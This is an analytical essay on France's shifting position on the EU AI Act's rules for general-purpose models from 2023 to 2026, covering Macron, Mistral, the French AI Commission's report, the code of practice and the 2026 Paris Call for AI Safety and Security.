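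Macron was right about Britain and the United States. Institut Montaigne's *Pour une autorité française de l'IA* explains that both countries focused on evaluating the few most capable models for risks to national security, without imposing governance measures in advance. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 did require developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and to share the results of their safety tests. But it did not require them to reduce the risks they found, and it imposed nothing like the EU's copyright duties on ordinary models.

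China is harder to fit into his argument. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, applied to services offered to the public. Providers had to use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". If their services could influence public opinion, they also had to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The EU deal required no comparable political control, and most of its requirements for models concerned paperwork.

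The Chinese measures exempted research and products not offered to the public, and in that respect they were closer to the French idea of regulating uses. Yet China was probably stricter than the EU for a company that wanted to release a chatbot, and Macron placed China well ahead of Europe. The measures show that a country can regulate generative AI heavily and still be among those Macron feared, but they were only four months old, too recent to show that strict rules do no harm.

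### Capital and computing power

The AI Act could not have caused the lag Macron described, since no part of it applied yet. Companies might have held back in anticipation of it, or because of older laws such as the EU's data protection rules, but he offered no evidence of either.

Money is a better explanation. According to figures from the investment fund Atomico, cited by Mediavilla, investors had put 26.3 billion into AI in the United States and 5.8 billion in Europe by the end of September 2023. The ratio, about 4.5 to one, is smaller than the ten to one Le Maire had given in Rome, but still large. Microsoft alone had invested more than $10 billion in OpenAI. In mid-November the head of Aleph Alpha said such sums put his firm in "existential danger".

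Computing power was the other weakness. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the European cloud computing market, and Nvidia supplied the chips. As the French Treasury (DG Trésor) acknowledges, France has no company comparable to the world leaders in making chips or renting out computing capacity, and repealing the rules for foundation models would not have created one.

Mistral's funding complicates both sides' arguments. The American fund Andreessen Horowitz led the round and may have contributed as much as €200 million, so the company that Macron celebrated depended heavily on foreign capital. But its investors had known since June that strict rules were possible, and they still valued a company with 22 employees at about $2 billion. Either they expected France to weaken the rules or they did not think the rules mattered much. Mensch was also more positive than Macron, telling Mediavilla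 that Europeans had not started first but had caught up well.

Regulation could still make a weak position worse. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry group DigitalEurope, argued that companies would spend money on lawyers instead of engineers. That was a good argument for light duties on small developers, which the deal largely provided.

### Vestager's reply

Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's vice-president for digital policy, answered the criticism in an interview with the Financial Times. She said the law would strengthen innovation and research and that it "creates predictability and legal certainty on the market", according to ANSA (2024). Barrot had made much the same argument at VivaTech in June.

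Without common rules, a company buying a general model could not know what its developer had to disclose, and each of the 27 EU countries could have written its own requirements. A reader on the technology forum Slashdot (2023) objected that companies did not need a new law to know where they stood, because Europe's legal systems already worked fairly well, but this underestimates the problem for general models.

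But Vestager promised more certainty than the deal could deliver. Nobody had written the codes of practice yet, the AI Office that was to supervise the models did not exist, and the Commission could designate models below the threshold. The negotiators did provide some certainty by putting a numerical threshold in the law instead of leaving the Commission to set the criteria later.

### France agrees

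In mid-December, France, Germany and Italy were holding early discussions about changing or blocking the agreement, according to Računalniške novice and Financial News Agency's *Macron warns that the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act may*. People close to the negotiations still expected the law to pass.

The voting rules help to explain why. France, Germany and Italy were one government short of a blocking minority, and at the end of January Germany announced that it would approve the text. France and Italy would have needed at least two more governments to block it. By then the Union had already celebrated the deal as the world's first comprehensive AI law.

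The member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024. France assented on two conditions: the law had to balance transparency against business secrets and limit the administrative burden on high-risk systems. The compromise of early December had already partly met the first condition by requiring training summaries "without prejudice of trade secrets", as Open Future had reported. The second concerned uses of AI, which France had always agreed to regulate. Neither condition affected the two tiers or the principle that the law should apply to models. CISAC, an international confederation of authors' societies, applauded the vote because it expected the Act to protect creators, whose works developers use for training.

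Le Maire continued to argue against early regulation after his government had accepted binding rules for foundation models. In *Discours de Bruno Le Maire à l'occasion de l'ouverture du Hub* (2024), the speech he gave on 15 February at the opening of Google's AI centre in Paris, he complained that Europeans habitually regulate before they innovate. He said France would innovate first and add "all the barriers that are necessary" afterwards. People who start by regulating an innovation, he argued, generally have not mastered it.

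He did not mention the AI Act, which France had approved thirteen days earlier. He named investment and financial capacity, not regulation, as Europe's first weakness. He said AI needed tens of billions of euros, which banks could not supply alone, so Europe urgently had to unite its capital markets. This diagnosis fits the evidence better than Macron's remark in Toulouse, and European governments could have acted on it without changing the Act.

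### Mistral and Microsoft

On 26 February Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. Microsoft would offer Mistral's models through its cloud service, Azure, and invest €15 million. The same day, Mistral released Mistral Large, its most capable model so far. Users could not download it, so the open-source exemption would not apply to it.

The announcement embarrassed those who had defended lighter rules for the sake of European independence. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act, suggested that the talk of European champions had been a front for lobbying by large technology companies. There is no public evidence that Mistral opposed the rules on Microsoft's behalf, and it had its own reasons to oppose them. But her complaint had some basis, because the joint paper would have helped Microsoft's partner OpenAI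 more than Mistral.

Criticism in Paris was gentler. Mireille Clapot, a deputy from Macron's own party, asked the government in early March what it thought of Mistral's "renoncement à l'open source" (abandonment of open source) and of the partnership. Marina Ferrari, who had taken over the digital portfolio from Barrot, replied in the Assemblée nationale that Mistral had combined open and commercial products from the start. She called the partnership good news for France and Europe, and said Mistral's plan to sell through many channels would reduce the risk of economic concentration.

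Her first point is consistent with what L'Express wrote in January. Her second depends on whether those other channels would also belong to American companies. Microsoft's €15 million was about 4 percent of what Mistral raised in December, so Mistral was probably not drawn mainly by the money. Azure gave Mistral access to business customers it would have struggled to reach from a borrowed office in Paris.

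## March 2024 to 2026: the French AI Commission's report and the policy that followed

On 13 March 2024, the day the European Parliament approved the final AI Act, Macron received the report of the expert commission his government had set up the previous September. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, chair of the board of the École normale supérieure in Paris, had led the work. The English version, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), contains 25 recommendations, none of which is for France to reopen the rules on models.

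The commission said it reached its conclusions independently of the executive and parliament. Its fifteen members sat in a personal capacity, and the report represents a majority consensus among them. Besides Arthur Mensch and Cédric O, they included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, as well as the trade unionist Franca Salis-Madinier and the copyright scholar Alexandra Bensamoun.

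The report is therefore not a statement of government policy. But the government chose the commission's members and asked them to help put France "at the forefront of the AI revolution", and Macron later made Bouverot his envoy for the AI summit in Paris. Two of the fifteen members also had a financial interest in Mistral. The report is good evidence of the advice the government was getting, but weaker evidence of what disinterested experts thought.

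### From lagging to building

The French commission began by noting that the United States was investing 20 times as much money in AI as France, or three to four times as much "for comparable wealth". Between 2001 and 2022, wealth per person had grown by 29 percent in the United States and 14 percent in France. The members linked this gap to digital technology and expected AI to widen it.

The commission estimated that automation could add €250 billion to €420 billion to France's annual output after ten years, or about 9 to 15 percent of its 2023 GDP of roughly €2.8 trillion. In a simpler estimate, Aghion told parliament that AI might add one percentage point to annual growth for a decade if it resembles electricity or computers. That compounds to about 10.5 percent, or €290 billion, near the bottom of the commission's range. The commission expected automation to stop raising growth once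 every company had adopted AI, although growth might stay higher if AI also speeds up research.

These gains come from using AI, regardless of who built it. The commission accepted this, writing that France could not wait for European tools and that Europe would probably not fully master the technology in the medium term. The GDP estimate therefore supports fast adoption, but does not by itself justify building French models, let alone relaxing the rules for them.

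The Commission's members gave several reasons for building AI models in France. They argued that AI models, unlike multiplication tables, are not neutral. ChatGPT credits the Wright brothers with the first aeroplane flight, while a French person might name Clément Ader, and 93 percent of the training data for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was in English. The members also argued that a country using AI in defence or energy needs to know how the model was trained and where it is weak, and that profits go abroad if everyone in France buys foreign tools.

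The point about defence and energy is the most serious of these, but it supports regulation at least as well as it supports industrial policy. A ministry that wants to know how an American model was trained can pay for a French model instead, or it can rely on a law that requires the American developer to disclose the information. Legally required disclosure is much cheaper, but France had opposed most of it in 2023.

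The members also explained Europe's weakness differently from Macron, who had warned in Toulouse against regulating faster than competitors. They blamed low investment, risk aversion, bureaucracy in public research and a lack of public engagement with technology. They wrote that Europe had done "too little, too late" over the previous two decades, and they listed "belated regulation" among its failings.

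### What the money was for

The plan would have cost about €5 billion of public money a year for five years, or 0.3 percent of public spending. According to Bouverot, France had previously committed €3 billion over eight years. A €10 billion "France & AI" fund would support companies, with €3 billion from the state and €7 billion from private investors. The table shows some of the French commission's costs for its recommendations.

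| Recommendation | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| A European industry for AI chips | €7.7 billion |
| Digital and AI tools for public services | €5.5 billion |
| Investment in digital companies | €3.6 billion |
| Diplomacy for a global governance of AI | €300 million |
| Public and private evaluation of AI systems | €15 million |
| Implementing the AI Act's transparency duties | Nothing |

Testing AI costs far less than making chips, so part of the difference in scale is to be expected. But €15 million is €3 million a year for evaluating AI in every sector, which is hard to reconcile with the importance the members gave evaluation in the text.

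### The commission on regulation

The French commission was less hostile to regulation than its membership might suggest. It warned that "excessive or ill-sized public intervention" could harm innovation disproportionately, but it also wrote that AI's effects on society justify intervention whether or not France builds the technology. It was discreet about the joint paper with Germany and Italy, mentioning only a French position "aimed at reconciling the two imperatives of protection and innovation".

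The Commission's report called the prospect of an AI that threatens humanity "still hypothetical" and said it might never materialize. The report handled the opposing view carelessly. It described a spring 2023 declaration that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but its footnote cites the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked for a pause in training large models. The Center for AI Safety released the declaration two months after that letter.

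They nevertheless wanted France to be able to evaluate "the most advanced AI systems" to anticipate new risks. This does not fit well with the joint paper's premise that the risks lie in the application, because testing an advanced system for unknown dangers means studying its capabilities before knowing what people will use it for.

The members also backed the AI Act's requirement that developers disclose information about their training data, which the joint paper had left out. They asked for common standards to make disclosure simple for developers and rights holders. They worried that the Act could force small companies into "cumbersome manual documentation" unless regulators designed the requirements so that developers' existing software would produce most of the documents automatically. Automating the documentation seems to be a better way to limit the burden on start-ups than having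 no duty at all.

Within France, they rejected a single AI authority and preferred to leave supervision to the regulators of each market, with shared technical resources. This applied the old French principle of regulating uses to enforcement. The approach works for a medical device or a credit score, but it leaves unclear which regulator should examine a general model. Under the AI Act, that job belongs to the European Commission anyway.

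The commission's boldest proposal was a World AI Organization. States would hold half the seats, and researchers, companies, public-interest bodies and territories the other half. The organization would assess the science of AI, as the UN's climate panel does for climate change, and set binding standards for AI systems and their audits. The commission was advising a government that had just fought binding European rules, but global standards would apply equally to a company's foreign competitors, which removes the objection that Europe would be regulating alone. However, the commission proposed to begin with a coalition of like-minded countries, and a coalition without the United States and China would have the same problem as the EU.

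Mistral's interest is easiest to see in the pages on open models. The members concluded that open models pose no significant additional risk compared with closed ones. They acknowledged that open models cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70 percent, but argued that restrictions would achieve nothing because models with these abilities were already circulating. That is true of the models of early 2024, but the argument doesn't apply to a later open model with a dangerous ability that earlier ones lacked. Nobody can withdraw such a model once people have downloaded it.

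### Questions in parliament

Aghion and Bouverot presented the report to members of both chambers of the French parliament on 26 March. The parliament's office for assessing scientific and technological choices (OPECST) recorded the session in *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024). OPECST's president, Stéphane Piednoir, asked at the start whether regulation should cover the technology or its uses, but neither guest answered him directly.

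The deputy Alexandre Sabatou asked whether the AI Act would hold France back. Bouverot replied that it had been adopted and the task now was to apply it in the simplest and most relevant way, with independent public researchers helping the regulators. She did not defend the joint paper or ask for the Act to be revised. Sabatou also doubted that €25 billion over five years could challenge the American giants, when OpenAI alone was worth more than €100 billion. Aghion answered that public money would attract private money, as it had when France built its railways.

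Bouverot said France lagged in both public and private investment, but gave no figures when asked how much of the gap each accounted for. She regretted that the commission had not dealt better with AI's environmental impact.

Aghion saw market power as the main obstacle to growth. He said that American growth had risen with information technology in the late 1990s and then stagnated because a few large groups came to keep innovative companies out. He feared that the same would happen with AI, since few companies control the data and computing power. By this reasoning, the remedy for a burdensome law would be competition policy and light duties for newcomers, since exempting all developers would also protect the dominant ones.

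### Simplify and "resynchronise"

At the AI summit he hosted in Paris in February 2025, Macron promised simpler rules and said Europe had to "resynchronise" with the rest of the world. The summit did not found a World AI Organization, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even its non-binding declaration.

According to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France, and the president of the European Commission said the EU would mobilise €200 billion. In the United States, OpenAI and its partners had just announced Stargate, a data-centre project of about $500 billion over four years. The French sum was more than twenty times the annual public budget that Aghion and Bouverot had requested. But it was a total of announced investments, and much of it was foreign capital for data centres, which give France computing power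 but not ownership of any model.

The government had meanwhile prioritized AI adoption. The Cour des comptes (2025), France's public audit court, says the national AI strategy aimed to spread AI through the economy in 2023–2025.

### Mistral signs the code

The code of practice for general-purpose AI models appeared on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began to apply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, which is similar to the joint paper's model card but more detailed.

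A week earlier, Mensch had joined dozens of European chief executives in an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act, including its rules for models. The European Commission refused, and Mistral signed the whole code that month. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also signed it. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

Mistral's signature suggests that it considered the rules bearable. It does not show that the company had changed its mind, because the duties were going to apply to it anyway and the code was the easiest way to show compliance. In 2023 the three governments had wanted a code instead of legal duties. Two years later Mistral, their leading example of a threatened company, accepted a code in addition to those duties.

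### A delay for the wrong rules

France had more success in seeking a delay. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, France and Germany called for a twelve-month postponement of the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses. The next day the European Commission proposed a longer postponement, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The duties for developers of general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

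France encouraged a proposal that would delay the rules on uses while applying those on models, the reverse of what it had wanted in 2023.

One practical reason was that companies were supposed to prove compliance for high-risk uses through technical standards, which the European standards bodies had not finished. The French commission had already called their 2026 target ambitious. The code of practice for models was ready, so regulating models turned out to be quicker than regulating high-risk uses. This weakens the joint paper's claim that application rules were the tested and manageable kind, although a code written by experts in under a year is also easier to produce than formal standards for dozens of industries.

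Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reproduces his summary, which listed three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the risks of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and "responsabiliser les acteurs qui développent des modèles" (making those who develop models take responsibility). Three years earlier, he had asked Europe to regulate uses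 rather than technologies.

The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), goes well beyond uses. The signatories commit to ensuring "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life, under the oversight of national authorities and with independent evaluation. Developers of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, promise to:

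- disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks;
- support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk";
- build mechanisms to shut a model down, including during training and internal use.

In the text, which Mistral also signed, the governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. They list loss of control, which the French commission had treated as hypothetical in 2024, among the risks to address. They also recognise the danger of people stripping the safeguards from open models, but want to keep the benefits of openness.

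France still preferred voluntary commitments, however. The Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it has no means of enforcement. Inside the EU, it adds little to the AI Act, which already requires developers of the most capable models to test them and report serious incidents. Its main addition is the shutdown mechanisms, which the 2023 deal had not listed.

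The list of signatories also shows the limits of a voluntary approach. Government.nl names nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, while Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies. Neither count includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. The AI Act applies to both companies in Europe regardless of what they sign.

### The Toulouse prediction after three years

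Macron had feared that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced or invented. Europe still produces large models. In late October 2026, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. But the strongest models are American, and the best open ones are Chinese.

Large 4 may well belong in the AI Act's upper tier. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so if the model used all its parameters on every token, it would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations after only 1.7 trillion tokens. But large models often use a small share of their parameters at a time. With 50 billion active parameters, for instance, Mistral would have needed about 33 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, which is a lot but possible. Publishing the weights would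 not exempt the model from the upper tier's duties.

The ranking cannot show whether the Act has held back European developers. The United States led before the Act existed, and the duties on models bind every developer that sells in the EU, so OpenAI has to meet them there just as Mistral does. These duties can hold back a European company relative to an American one only if the European company is less able to bear the cost or depends more on the European market. Both are plausible, but a ranking of models does not measure either.

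China now offers better evidence on the effects of regulation than it did in 2023. Its strict rules for public chatbots have been in force for more than three years, and Chinese developers now lead in open models, so heavy regulation evidently does not prevent success. But China also has a huge home market and a state that supports its AI companies, which may have outweighed the burden of its rules.

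Mistral's growth does not prove that the rules are harmless either, since it might have grown faster without them. Money has clearly mattered. In September 2025, a month after the duties on models took effect, the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral. That was more than three times what Mistral raised in December 2023. The German developer Aleph Alpha moved away from competing in large general models in 2024, before any of those duties applied.

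To measure the Act's effect, researchers would need more direct evidence of companies' decisions, such as releases that developers withheld from Europe because of the Act, start-ups that moved abroad, or compliance costs for firms of different sizes.

Testifying to the Assemblée nationale in 2026, Mensch argued that Europe should strengthen its position with its suppliers and become an exporter of technology. Macron's government was still pursuing the same goal on 2 December, when the Élysée published its *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026) and announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for European research in "sovereign" AI. Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reported the next day that the groups wanted to "win the AI race".
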